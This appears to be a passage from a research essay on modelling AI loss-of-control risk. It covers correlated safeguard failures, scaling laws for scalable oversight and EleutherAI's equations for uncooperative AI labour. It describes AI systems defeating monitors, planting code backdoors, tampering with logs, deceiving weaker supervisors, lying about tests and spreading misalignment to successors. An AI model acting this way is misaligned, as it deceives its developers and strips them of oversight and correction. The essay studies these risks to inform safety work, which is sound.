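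In the second case, the last two safeguards add no protection. If failures overlapped as much as the different failure rates allow, the total under the preprint's central values would rise from 12.4% to about 38%, with every threat probability and failure rate unchanged.

Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. For example, a flood can disable both a main pump and its backup if they are in the same basement. Aviation engineers look for shared causes with common cause analysis, which *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes as tracing events to a common source, such as a human error or a manufacturing defect.

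Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether AI alignment techniques are likely to fail together. Many AI companies now rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections in the expectation that some will fail. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated. They compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which techniques might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, although some differ noticeably from the rest. The comparison is theoretical, so it gives reasons to expect correlated failures but does not measure the correlation.

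Whether safeguards fail together also affects which one is worth adding. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second safeguard that fails 10% of the time, but always together with the first, leaves the chance that both fail at 10%. Adding a less reliable safeguard that fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, reduces that chance to 2%.

Dependence matters most when the individual safeguards are reliable. Three independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in a million demands. If in 1% of demands the three either all work or all fail, still with a 1% chance of failure, the combined rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as high. Making each safeguard more reliable does little to reduce this risk unless the improvement also addresses the shared cause.

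### Adding dependence to the calculation

The simplest correction adds one number, r, for the share of demands in which the safeguards share a single fate. In the remaining demands they fail independently. For three safeguards that each fail with probability f, the chance that all fail is

r × f + (1 − r) × f³

With a 20% chance of the threat and a failure rate of one half for each safeguard, the path's probability is 2.5% if r is 0, about 6.3% if r is 0.5, and 10% if r is 1. The modeller now has to estimate r, but there are hardly any data on how often AI safeguards fail together.

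Uncertain failure rates that rise and fall together need a different correction. A modeller can use a copula, a function that specifies how several uncertain quantities vary together without changing the distribution of each one. For the preprint's model, the computer would draw 23 correlated percentiles in each round and look up the value at each percentile in the corresponding triangular distribution. If the value drawn for alignment techniques was near the top of its range, the values for the other safeguards would tend to be near the top of theirs.

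Touzet and colleagues value this flexibility but say that choosing the right copula is difficult. Two copulas with the same overall correlation can differ in how often extreme values coincide, which matters most for rare disasters. The number of correlations also grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues note that 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 parameters form 45. The preprint's 23 inputs form 253 pairs. A modeller could use one correlation for all of them, but this would assume that sandboxing is as closely linked to international treaties as it is to monitoring.

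The Bayesian networks that Gomez suggested represent the causes of the dependence, using nodes for events or conditions and arrows for the links between them. Suppose the three safeguards in the example all depend on whether the AI system can recognize monitoring and work around it, and there is a 50% chance that it can. Each safeguard fails 80% of the time if it can and 20% of the time if it can't, so each still fails half the time overall. But all three fail together in 51.2% of cases with the ability and 0.8% of cases without it, or 26% on average. This makes the path's probability 5.2%, about twice the figure calculated by assuming the safeguards fail independently.

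A failure can also update the estimates in a network. If one safeguard fails, the probability that the system has the ability rises from 50% to 80%, and the expected failure rate of each remaining safeguard rises from 50% to 68%. In a model with independent safeguards, one failure would not change the estimates for the others.

Even this small network needs seven numbers for its safeguards and their shared cause, while the independent version needed three failure rates. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and each additional cause doubles the number. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that the uncertainty in such extra parameters can defeat the purpose of adding them, and they recommend using few parameters. They also say that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

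Leaving out dependence between safeguards is still an estimate of it, because it sets every correlation to zero. When the data cannot support a detailed network, a modeller can at least calculate the result with no dependence and with the strongest plausible dependence, and publish both. For the preprint's central values, a range of 12% to 38%, depending on how much the failures overlap, would describe current knowledge better than an interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

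### Capability as a common cause

The ability in the network example represents the capability of the system that the safeguards have to contain, which is the most important shared cause in models of AI risk. A flood threatens the pumps in one basement, but a system that is good at finding software flaws can use that skill against its sandbox, its monitoring and its shutdown mechanism. Jackson and colleagues observe that capabilities tend to advance together. A system that can write useful malware, for instance, is probably also good at evading detection.

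Suppose testers measure the three safeguards against a system that cannot evade monitoring. They find a failure rate of 20% for each and calculate a path probability of 0.16%. The next system can evade monitoring, and each safeguard now fails 80% of the time, which raises the path's probability to about 10%. Quadrupling each failure rate multiplies their product by 64. This calculation keeps the threat at 20%, although that could also rise with capability.

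Dung and Mai include extreme or sudden advances in capability among the conditions under which several alignment techniques may fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen inside an AI company. When the company replaces its coding agent with a newer model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. Several controls can therefore become too weak on the same day without anyone changing them.

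An appendix note in the preprint says that sandboxing becomes less effective as AI capability increases. But the preprint's formula has no variable for capability, so its failure rates can't change with it. Although the note could justify a high failure rate for sandboxing, the formula still couldn't account for sandboxing and kill switches being more likely to fail against the same system.

### The objection from systems theory

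Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that safety is a property of the whole system and can't be achieved by adding up the reliability of separate parts. She developed STAMP, an accident model in which accidents result from inadequate control, and STPA, a method of analysis based on it. If she is right, a model that multiplies failure rates would miss accidents in which nothing fails, even with better estimates of the rates and their correlations.

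*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies her method to AI. An analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information returns to each controller. Next, the analyst identifies when it would be unsafe to omit a control action, take it unnecessarily, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time, and works out why each could happen. Barrett and colleagues note that a loss can occur even when every part of the control loop works properly.

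Carlucci and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. Monitoring detects a problem, staff reach the right decision and the stop command works, but the company's procedure takes so long that the agent has already done harm. In a fault tree that covers whether the monitor, the staff and the switch function, all three would count as successes.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe several controls slowly weakening at once. Staff grant more exceptions to access rules, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision can be reasonable, but together they let the same problems pass through every control. The researchers therefore set aside fault trees, event trees and bowties. These methods trace accidents to failed components and assume an identifiable trigger, which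 a gradual loss of control may not have.

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay about Leveson's book of the same name, adds a difficulty specific to AI. Unlike a failed pump, an AI system could interfere with its own oversight by tampering with logs, misleading managers or influencing regulators. On this view, loss of control is often a series of breaches in which earlier ones make later ones easier, and such a series is hard to represent as six separate paths to a single event.

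A probabilistic model can still include much of this if the modeller defines the events well. In the coding-agent case, the probability of the event "the stop command arrives too late" depends on how quickly the agent acts and how quickly the company responds. The gradual weakening of controls can be a node in a Bayesian network, with arrows to monitoring, review and access restrictions. Touzet and colleagues accept Leveson's criticism of simply adding failure probabilities. They recommend combining fault or event trees, which map the routes to harm, with methods such as Bayesian networks, which represent the dependence between steps.

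This reply works only for interactions that somebody has thought of. Leveson's method can help analysts find more of them, but it doesn't supply probabilities, and Barrett and colleagues say that no method guarantees a complete list. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and chose not to rank the dangers they found because they had no operational data on how often each occurs. A developer could use their analysis to decide which events to include in a model, but would still need measurements to estimate how likely those events are.

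Feedback loops are harder to include. Carlucci and colleagues describe one in which an agent's code becomes part of the company's codebase, and the tests and review standards gradually come to reflect the agent's own judgements. Any systematic flaw in its work can then become part of the baseline that reviewers use to look for flaws. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop because its arrows cannot form a cycle. A modeller can get around this by repeating the network for each month or year, with arrows from one period to the next. But Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling change over time greatly increases the number of parameters. Here, each added parameter would describe how quickly an AI system weakens the controls people use to check it.

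## Making oversight success depend on the capability gap

The six-path model gives sandboxing the same 60% failure rate against every system between now and 2070. The rate could instead rise as the overseen system becomes more capable relative to its overseer, but the model would then need a rule for how fast it rises.

Engels, Baek and colleagues propose such a rule in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, posted in April 2025 and later presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The paper replaces the fixed rate with a curve that gives the probability of successful oversight for any capability gap, which is how much more capable the overseen system is than its overseer. The curve comes from treating oversight as a game that one side wins and the other loses.

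### Elo ratings as a scale

Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer has a rating of G and the overseen system a rating of H, the overseer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time when its rating equals that of the AI it oversees, 36% when it is 100 points behind, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9.1% when it is 400 points behind. Only the difference in ratings matters, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change these probabilities.

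Gomez used the same S-shaped curve, but she had to choose its steepness, its threshold and the scales of both sides herself. In an Elo system, the steepness only defines the size of a point. Overseers and the systems they oversee share a scale because both sides' ratings come from the results of games between them. This removes the difficulty Sienicki and Sienicki found in subtracting two unrelated indices, though only for one game at a time.

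### Separate scores for general capability and for each game

A model that writes well may still be poor at spotting lies, so the researchers use several ratings for each model. For general capability, they use its rating on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For each oversight game, they also calculate separate ratings for the model as overseer and as the system that resists oversight.

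They expect a game rating to depend on general capability in three stages. Below some level a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level the game rating rises in a straight line. Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows, and the line goes flat again. In the rising part,

G = a + m × g

where g is the overseer's general rating, m is the slope and a is the intercept. The overseen side has its own slope and intercept.

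To fit the curves, the researchers had the models play each other many times in both roles. They chose the game ratings that best predicted the observed win rates and plotted them against the Arena ratings. They then compared four shapes, from a straight line to the full three-stage curve, using a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters. As a check, they first tried a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding between one and four and whoever reaches 21 wins, and found all three stages.

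The four oversight games are more elaborate:

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of higher general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters who argue for opposite answers | Judges improve, debaters do not |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a planted flaw | Both sides improve, the overseen side faster |
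| Wargames | A monitor tries to contain an AI system in a simulated company | Both sides improve, overseers faster |

The slopes determine what happens when both sides advance together. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the overseen system's is 0.5, a gain of 100 general points for both improves the overseer's position in the game by 50 points, even though the general gap has not changed. If only the overseen system gains 100 points, the overseer's position worsens by 50. Unless the slopes are equal, the success rate at a general gap of 400 points therefore also depends on where the two systems are on the scale. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight that give the overseer both a higher intercept and a steeper slope.

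Backdoor Code is the worrying case because its slopes favour the overseen side. But more capable models did better there only because they produced more flaws that worked as intended. Reviewers were no more likely to miss a working flaw if a stronger model had written it. The slope may therefore flatten once models can produce working flaws nearly every time, unless they also become better at concealing them.

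### Nested oversight

Nested oversight lets an overseer handle a much stronger system indirectly, through a series of smaller steps. At each step, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next trusted overseer if the oversight succeeds. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Adding steps makes the capability gap at each one smaller, but it also adds chances to fail.

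Which effect is larger depends on the game. If the gap is 400 points, both slopes equal 1, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage when general capability is equal, a single step succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, so both succeed about 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the figure falls slightly, to 56%. In a neutral game, where equal general capability means equal chances, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps only 5.8%.

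The paper's mathematical analysis agrees with these examples. When a game gives the overseen side an advantage at equal capability, a single step is best. When a game favours overseers very strongly, the best number of steps approaches

general gap × ln(10) / 400

or about one step for every 174 points. Under the fitted curves for Mafia, Debate and Wargames, wider gaps call for more steps. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, and a single step is best beyond it.

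With the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight across a gap of 400 Elo points succeeds 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The plain Elo formula gives 9.1%, which is also the best result that nesting can achieve in the neutral game above. Only Debate improves on the formula by more than 5 percentage points. The improvement in Wargames is 0.3 percentage points, which is smaller than the effect of changing one rating in the formula by 10 Elo points.

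Debate isn't really an exception, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players in the other three games almost never win. At this gap the judge is only 1.7 percentage points better than chance. Success in Debate approaches 50% as the gap widens further, so when Engels and colleagues report that the chances of winning fall close to zero beyond about 1,000 points, they must be referring to the other three games.

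The researchers instructed the overseen models to resist, so an oversight success rate of 10% means that oversight fails in 90% of cases *if the system tries to defeat it*. To estimate the probability of losing control, a modeller still has to multiply this failure rate by the system's propensity to try, which may itself depend on the capability gap. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which deception of a weaker supervisor became more pronounced as the gap grew. If that holds generally, a wider gap makes a system both more likely to try to defeat oversight and more likely to succeed.

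### The models behind the curves

The researchers published a list of 14 models, which they tested mostly between February and April 2025. The weakest was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with an Arena rating of 1103, and the strongest was a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, with 1377. Their ratings are 274 points apart, so no tested pair had a gap of 400. All four headline rates come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, which assumes that neither side has reached its plateau.

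Much stronger models have since appeared. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's general text ranking with 1527 points, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the scale has not shifted, that is 150 points above the strongest model in the study, and users would prefer Gemini's answers to that model's about 70% of the time. A modeller who extends the lines to 1527 assumes that they stay straight.

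Arena ratings may also be a poor measure of the capabilities that matter for oversight. IT之家 notes that they reflect users' preferences, not absolute ability. In the general ranking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 1503 points and its newer Claude Fable 5.2 has 1502. In the front-end programming ranking, Fable 5.2 comes first and Opus 4.6 is outside the top ten. Using the general ranking to estimate how well an overseer reviews code would therefore miss what may be a considerable difference between the two models.

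*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the general gap. The study paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One debater proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second, the critic, said whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It helped Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5% of the problems alone, to judge Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%. It made no measurable difference for a pair of OpenAI models that were much closer in ability, at 59% and 68%.

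The successes differed from the failures in whether the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and whether the judge checked the criticism. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also let the critic agree with the proposer, whereas the debaters in the 2025 study had to take opposite sides. So the results don't refute the earlier curve for Debate, but they suggest that a modeller should measure the gap in the particular skill that oversight requires, because oversight can work despite a large gap in general capability. There may be a limit, since *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study of weak judges and strong models as finding that oversight breaks down when the gap becomes too large.

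The evidence on Mafia is also mixed. *WOLF* (2025) lists several studies of similar games in which models lied convincingly but detected lies poorly. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao and Vats (2026) had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia. An automated detector identified the hidden players less accurately in these games than in 28 games between people. These findings are compatible with a curve whose slope favours overseers, because detection can improve faster than deception and still be worse at present. Kao and Vats tested only one model, so their result has no bearing on the slope.

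### Keeping control over repeated rounds

Even a good success rate per round may not be enough if oversight has to succeed repeatedly. Let p be the probability that it fails in one round, for example each time a company introduces a new model. As with yearly risks, the chances of getting through each round multiply, so the probability of keeping control for N independent rounds is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If the failure rate per round, p, is 5%, the chance of keeping control through 20 rounds is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For that chance to be 90%, p would have to be about 0.5%.

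Engels and colleagues call the probability that humans fail to control a superintelligent system in one instance of nested oversight the Compton constant. They also define a control half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has dropped to 50%. If the rounds are τ apart, it is

τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 5%, the half-life is about 13.5 rounds, which is 13.5 years at one round a year or 13.5 months at one a month. A developer can therefore reduce the risk over a given period by introducing new systems less often, provided that the larger jumps in capability between systems don't raise p.

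The constant is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly estimated the risk that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, put his limit at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces the story to a published interview that gave the figure as three in a million, a tenth of that. He found no calculation that could have produced it. The physicist Hans Bethe, whom Kent consulted through an intermediary, thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". The scientists' actual analysis gave physical reasons why a runaway reaction could not happen and did not include a probability.

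Kent also gives an example of people forgetting to compound risk. One group of physicists calculated that the risk of a particle collider destroying the Earth during a ten-year run was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. If the risk per run were at that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in those 50 million runs would be about 63%.

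### Independence, permanence and realism

The 36% figure assumes that p is the same in every round and that past success is not evidence about future rounds. Uncertainty about p makes a long run safer than the formula implies, as it did for the safeguard that either always works or never does. If there is a 50% chance that oversight never fails and a 50% chance that it fails with probability 10% in each round, the chance of failure in the first round is still 5%, but the chance of keeping control through 20 rounds is about 56%.

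Growing capability has the opposite effect. If the failure rate again starts at 5%, but the overseen system gains 20 points on its overseer in the game each round, the failure rate reaches about 32% by the 20th round. The chance of having kept control throughout is then only about 3%. A model with a fixed failure rate would put that chance at 36%, so using a curve makes the greatest difference in this case. Whether the gap widens depends partly on how much AI systems contribute to better oversight.

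It is also doubtful that the steps within a round of nested oversight are independent. A system that defeats its overseer undetected becomes the overseer at the next step, and systems from one developer may share a flaw that could make several steps fail together (a common-cause failure). The researchers tested single steps and multiplied the results, and they acknowledge that real dependencies between steps could make errors larger or smaller.

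The formula also treats the first failure as permanent. Engineers contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so people can recover from at least some failures. If they regained control after nine failures in ten, a failure rate of 5% would mean a 0.5% risk of permanent loss per round, and the chance of avoiding it for 20 rounds would be about 90%. But people would have to outmaneuver the same system to regain control, so the recovery rate should also fall as the capability gap widens.

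The hardest assumption to test is that the games resemble deployment. A deployed system might pursue a goal over months, while the models in the games followed a prompt for a short contest. In Wargames, one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the events and decided who had won, so the ratings partly measure which plans it found convincing. The overseers were also all AI models. In a real company, people would make some of the decisions, and they have no Arena rating that could be used to calculate a capability gap.

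Engels and colleagues accept that their games are simple and suggest repeating the method in more realistic settings, where they think the failure rate could serve as an estimate of the Compton constant. They contrast the lack of such figures with US safety limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for civilian aircraft and one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Developers would need to run about 30,000 independent rounds without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that oversight fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 rounds.

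## Models in which capabilities and safeguards change each other over time

An oversight curve can model a failure rate that rises with the capability gap, but the modeller still has to decide how the gap will change over time. AI systems now affect both sides of that gap, since they do part of the research that makes their successors more capable and help build the monitors meant to catch those successors misbehaving. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and explains that automating the research could widen or narrow it.

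In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a system of equations, written mainly by David Johnston, that models this feedback. As long as most AI labour supports oversight, monitoring has a chance of keeping up with capability. If a growing share of that labour undermines oversight, people lose the help they need to notice the problem. With the model's central values, the share of AI labour that undermines oversight rises from 5% to about 25% and stays there.

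### Two kinds of AI labour

In this model, AI labour means the work that AI systems do to build the next generation of AI, measured by its effect on progress. If AI labour equals human labour, removing the AI labour would roughly halve the speed of progress. Human labour stays constant while AI labour grows.

Labour is uncooperative if a sufficiently mature audit, perhaps years later, would flag it as misbehaviour and if it tends to reproduce itself in successor systems. Cooperative labour would pass the audit and tends to make successors cooperative too. EleutherAI counts tasks rather than systems, so a model that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks contributes to both kinds of labour.

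Uncooperative labour has two sources:

- Leakage is what people and cooperative AI systems produce by accident, for instance through an oversight in training that nobody notices.
- Self-propagation is what uncooperative labour produces itself. It can shape a successor's training on purpose, or its habits can simply carry over because new training pipelines reuse much of the old ones.

Leakage occurs only from cooperative to uncooperative systems, because carelessness can make a successor less cooperative than its predecessor but is unlikely to make it more cooperative.

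The model also has three stocks that describe the state of monitoring. One covers misbehaviour that developers have documented but not yet fixed, and another covers misbehaviour they have fixed. The third, which EleutherAI calls evasion, covers the ways of misbehaving that monitoring misses. Evasion grows partly because larger and more automated systems are harder to monitor, and partly because uncooperative labour works on avoiding detection.

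### The equations

EleutherAI measures time by the growth of automation, using σ = ln(A/A₀), where A is AI labour and A₀ is its starting value. One unit passes each time AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, so there is no need to forecast how fast AI will advance. If all kinds of production speed up by the same factor, that factor cancels when one pool's growth is divided by total growth, so a fast and a slow takeoff follow the same path and differ only in their dates.

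In slightly simplified notation, u is the uncooperative share of AI labour, c = 1 − u is the cooperative share, and h is human labour divided by AI labour. The gross production of uncooperative labour is

G = k_AI × c + k_human × h + r × u

The first two terms are leakage from cooperative AI and from people. The third is self-propagation, and r = 1 means that uncooperative labour reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative labour does. Fixes intercept a share O_fix of all this, and the rest enters the workforce:

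u′ = γ × ((1 − O_fix) × G / F − u)

The prime marks the change per unit of σ. The fraction is the uncooperative share of all new production, and u moves towards it at a speed set by γ, which depends on how quickly new systems replace old ones. F is total new production:

F = c + h + r × u − δ × O_fix × G

Here δ is the fraction of intercepted work that is wasted. An output filter discards the work, whereas retraining can make a misbehaving model cooperative without making it less capable. Human labour follows h′ = −h, so h halves whenever AI labour doubles.

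The three stocks, all per unit of AI labour, are b for documented misbehaviour, s for fixed misbehaviour and x for evasion:

b′ = M / F − ρ × b − b

s′ = ρ × b − s

x′ = E / F − x

M is new monitoring and E is new evasion. The term ρ × b moves problems from documented to fixed. The last term in each equation is dilution, because monitoring built for today's systems covers a smaller part of a larger workforce. The two inflows are

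M = m × (c + h)

E = p × F + a × m × u

Only people and cooperative AI produce monitoring. The full model lets them differ in skill, but its central values treat them as equal. Evasion has a passive part, p × F, which arrives with automation itself, and a deliberate part, in which a compares the evasion from a unit of uncooperative labour with the monitoring from a unit of cooperative labour. Two ratios complete the system:

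O_obs = (b + s) / (b + s + x)

O_fix = s / (b + s + x)

O_obs is the share of misbehaviour that developers can see, and O_fix is the smaller share that they can stop. More uncooperative labour means less monitoring and more evasion, which lowers O_fix. Developers then stop a smaller share of the next generation's misbehaviour, and u rises again.

### A reduced case

A simplification makes the long-run result easy to calculate. Suppose there is no human labour, both pools reproduce equally well (r = 1), fixing destroys no work (δ = 0), leakage is a constant k, and the fixed share is a constant O. The uncooperative share stops changing when fixes remove as much as leakage adds:

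O × u = (1 − O) × k × (1 − u)

Solving for u gives

u = (1 − O)k / (O + (1 − O)k)

For k = 0.1, the uncooperative share settles at about 29% if O is 0.2, 13% if O is 0.4, and 6% if O is 0.6. If O is zero, the share rises to 100% however small the leakage is, because labour that becomes uncooperative never becomes cooperative again.

EleutherAI's central values are a leakage of 0.062 and a fixed share that starts at about 28%. With these values, the reduced formula gives 14%. Allowing for the work that fixes destroy, while holding the fixed share constant, raises this to about 16%. Feedback accounts for the rest of the rise to 25%. At the resting point of the full equations, the observed share of misbehaviour has fallen from 50% to about 34%, and the fixed share from 28% to about 19%.

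### Calibration and the central path

The calibration starts from measurements of deception in OpenAI's production traffic and of sabotage in Google DeepMind's simulated coding and research tasks, from which EleutherAI takes an observed rate of 2.5%. If monitors see half of all misbehaviour, the true rate is 5%. It then chooses the leakage at which production and suppression roughly balance at that level. These are the main inputs:

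| Input | Central value | Range in the sampled runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share at the start | 5% | Not varied | Observed rate divided by the share observed |
| Share of misbehaviour observed at the start | 50% | 30% to 90% | Monitoring experiments and cybersecurity |
| Leakage from people | 0.062 | 0.045 to 0.085 | Calculated from the starting share |
| Leakage from AI | 0.062 | 0.006 to 0.95 | Set equal to leakage from people |
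| Self-propagation, r | 1 | 0.85 to 1.35 | No direct measurement |
| Evasion relative to monitoring, a | 2 | 0.73 to 5.48 | Judgement about effort on each side |
| Fix rate, ρ | 1.27 | Not varied | Decline of known misbehaviour in newer Anthropic models |

EleutherAI estimates that AI assistance speeds up human developers by about 20%, so AI labour starts at a fifth of human labour. If AI labour doubles every five months, it matches human labour after about a year, but this parity is not a threshold in the model. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after parity, when AI labour is ten times human labour, and passes 20% more than five years after parity.

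At the start, leakage supplies about 88% of new uncooperative labour, mostly from people, because they still do most of the work. At the resting point, self-propagation supplies about 84%. As human labour becomes less important, leakage from AI roughly replaces leakage from people, and the uncooperative pool's self-propagation adds to it.

EleutherAI calls any path high-risk if the uncooperative share of labour goes above 10%. It describes this threshold as somewhat arbitrary, and chose it partly because the equations are meant for a world with far more cooperative than uncooperative labour. The equations don't include uncooperative systems attacking or capturing cooperative ones, or developers running out of capacity to suppress uncooperative systems. A share of 25% is outside the conditions the model suits best, so that figure is better evidence that the share passes 10% than of where it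 ends up.

### Which inputs change the result

Small changes to some inputs reverse the conclusion. The next table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay at their central values. The results for r = 1.04 and for no deliberate evasion come from solving the published equations, and the others are EleutherAI's.

| Change | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| Leakage from AI falls by half | About 10% |
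| Leakage falls to a tenth | About 1.5% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces 30% less effectively (r = 0.7) | About 10% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces 4% more effectively (r = 1.04) | 100% |
| Monitoring becomes three times as productive | About 10% |
| The fix rate becomes six times as high | About 10% |
| The fix rate rises without limit | About 8% |
| Uncooperative labour makes no effort to evade detection | About 18% |

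The case of r = 1.04 is the most troubling because it eventually leads to complete takeover, yet no experiment could currently distinguish it from r = 1, which leads to a stable minority. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated introduction to the model, warns that small perturbations of the central path can change the outcome in this way.

Even without deliberate evasion, the share settles at about 18%, because systems still become harder to monitor as they grow. The threefold improvement in monitoring works only because it reduces the effects of both this growing difficulty and deliberate evasion. If it reduced only the effect of deliberate evasion, the share would still settle at about 19%.

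Better fixing also helps only up to a point, because developers can fix only what they have observed. A lower initial uncooperative share, less leakage from people, or better human monitoring delays the rise, but the path converges to the same level once AI does most of the work.

EleutherAI concludes that developers invest too little in safety and suggests roughly tripling the investment. This follows from the central values, but the table shows that the support is weak. Present investment is ample if leakage is a tenth of the estimate, and tripling might not be enough if r is even slightly above the values tested in the threefold calculation.

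### From a share of labour to a probability

An uncooperative share of 25% means that a quarter of AI development work is of a kind that undermines oversight, not that the chance of losing control is 25%. People might keep control of such a workforce indefinitely, or they might lose it at a much lower share if the uncooperative work includes a few critical tasks.

EleutherAI ran the model with seven inputs drawn at random from ranges it considers plausible, and rejected combinations in which the observed share of misbehaviour would initially change by more than 10 percentage points a year. The uncooperative share ended above 10% in 65% of the remaining runs. A modeller whose beliefs match these ranges would therefore put the probability of a high-risk path at 65%, provided that the equations are right and policy stays the same.

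Reaching a probability of loss of control takes one more step:

P(loss) = 0.35 × P(loss, if the share stays low) + 0.65 × P(loss, if it doesn't)

EleutherAI doesn't estimate the two conditional probabilities, so they have to come from another model or from judgement. The equations give only the 35% and the 65%. If the conditional probabilities were 1% and 20%, the total would be about 13%, but if they were 1% and 2%, it would be below 2%.

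The estimated risk also depends on the period it covers. EleutherAI classified each run by its final state at σ = 220, which is about 130 years after the start at five months per doubling. To estimate the risk by 2040, a modeller would have to count only the runs that cross the threshold by then. Among runs that end above 20%, a quarter cross that level within about five months of parity between AI and human labour, but the slowest quarter take more than three years. A further 12% of the high-risk runs settle between 10% and 20%.

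The 65% depends largely on the sampled ranges. Although the central value of r gives neither pool an advantage, the range runs from 0.85 to 1.35, so 70% of draws favour uncooperative labour and 62% exceed 1.04, the value that turns the central path into a takeover. No draw is as low as the 0.7 that would make that path safe. The leakage range favours lower risk, with about 37% of draws below 0.03, the level that keeps the central path near 10%. Sampling r symmetrically around 1 would noticeably lower the proportion of high-risk runs without any change to the equations.

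### Assumptions that drive the outcome

The calibration treats all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating because EleutherAI expects misbehaviour to become more so. EleutherAI acknowledges that not all misbehaviour is self-propagating today. For example, when a model lies to a user about whether it ran a test, the lie usually has no effect on how the next model behaves. If only a tenth of misbehaviour is ever self-propagating, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5%. The central result therefore depends more on a forecast about future systems than on the measured 2.5%.

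Evidence on this point is only beginning to appear. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that agents prompted to have misaligned goals or values sometimes passed them to later, aligned agents through stored notes. This shows that misalignment can spread this way, but not how often it would in systems that weren't prompted to be misaligned.

The model treats leakage as constant, but there are arguments for both a rise and a fall. Leakage might rise because more capable systems will receive broader goals, such as increasing a company's market share, which conflict with honesty or caution more often than a narrow coding task does. It might also fall, because development led by AI might involve fewer mistakes than development led by people. EleutherAI kept the rate constant out of a general preference for constant rates, though some of its sampled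 runs have very high leakage.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, one generation of AI systems is imperfect but not hostile to its developers, and the next is almost entirely uncooperative. EleutherAI represents this change as a jump in leakage to 0.9. Monitoring and fixing would then both have to become 30 times as productive to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%.

Self-propagation is also constant, which hides the effect of selection. If some uncooperative behaviours reproduce themselves better than others, they will become more common with each generation, and the average r will rise. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reports a similar result from evolutionary theory. Once people stop penalising misaligned systems, alignment declines relative to self-directed behaviour if it puts systems at a disadvantage and no longer helps them reproduce.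 The decline is faster when more AI generations pass within a human generation.

Chance variation over time also raises the risk, because brief periods of rapid spread can do lasting damage that brief periods of slow spread do little to offset. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation fluctuate, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the fluctuations were.

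In the model, policy doesn't react to anything that happens. In reality, developers who saw misbehaviour rise might slow down or move staff to safety work, and if they did, the results would be too pessimistic. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that monitors never flag harmless work. Real monitors do, so tripling the monitoring effort would reduce productivity, an effect the equations omit.

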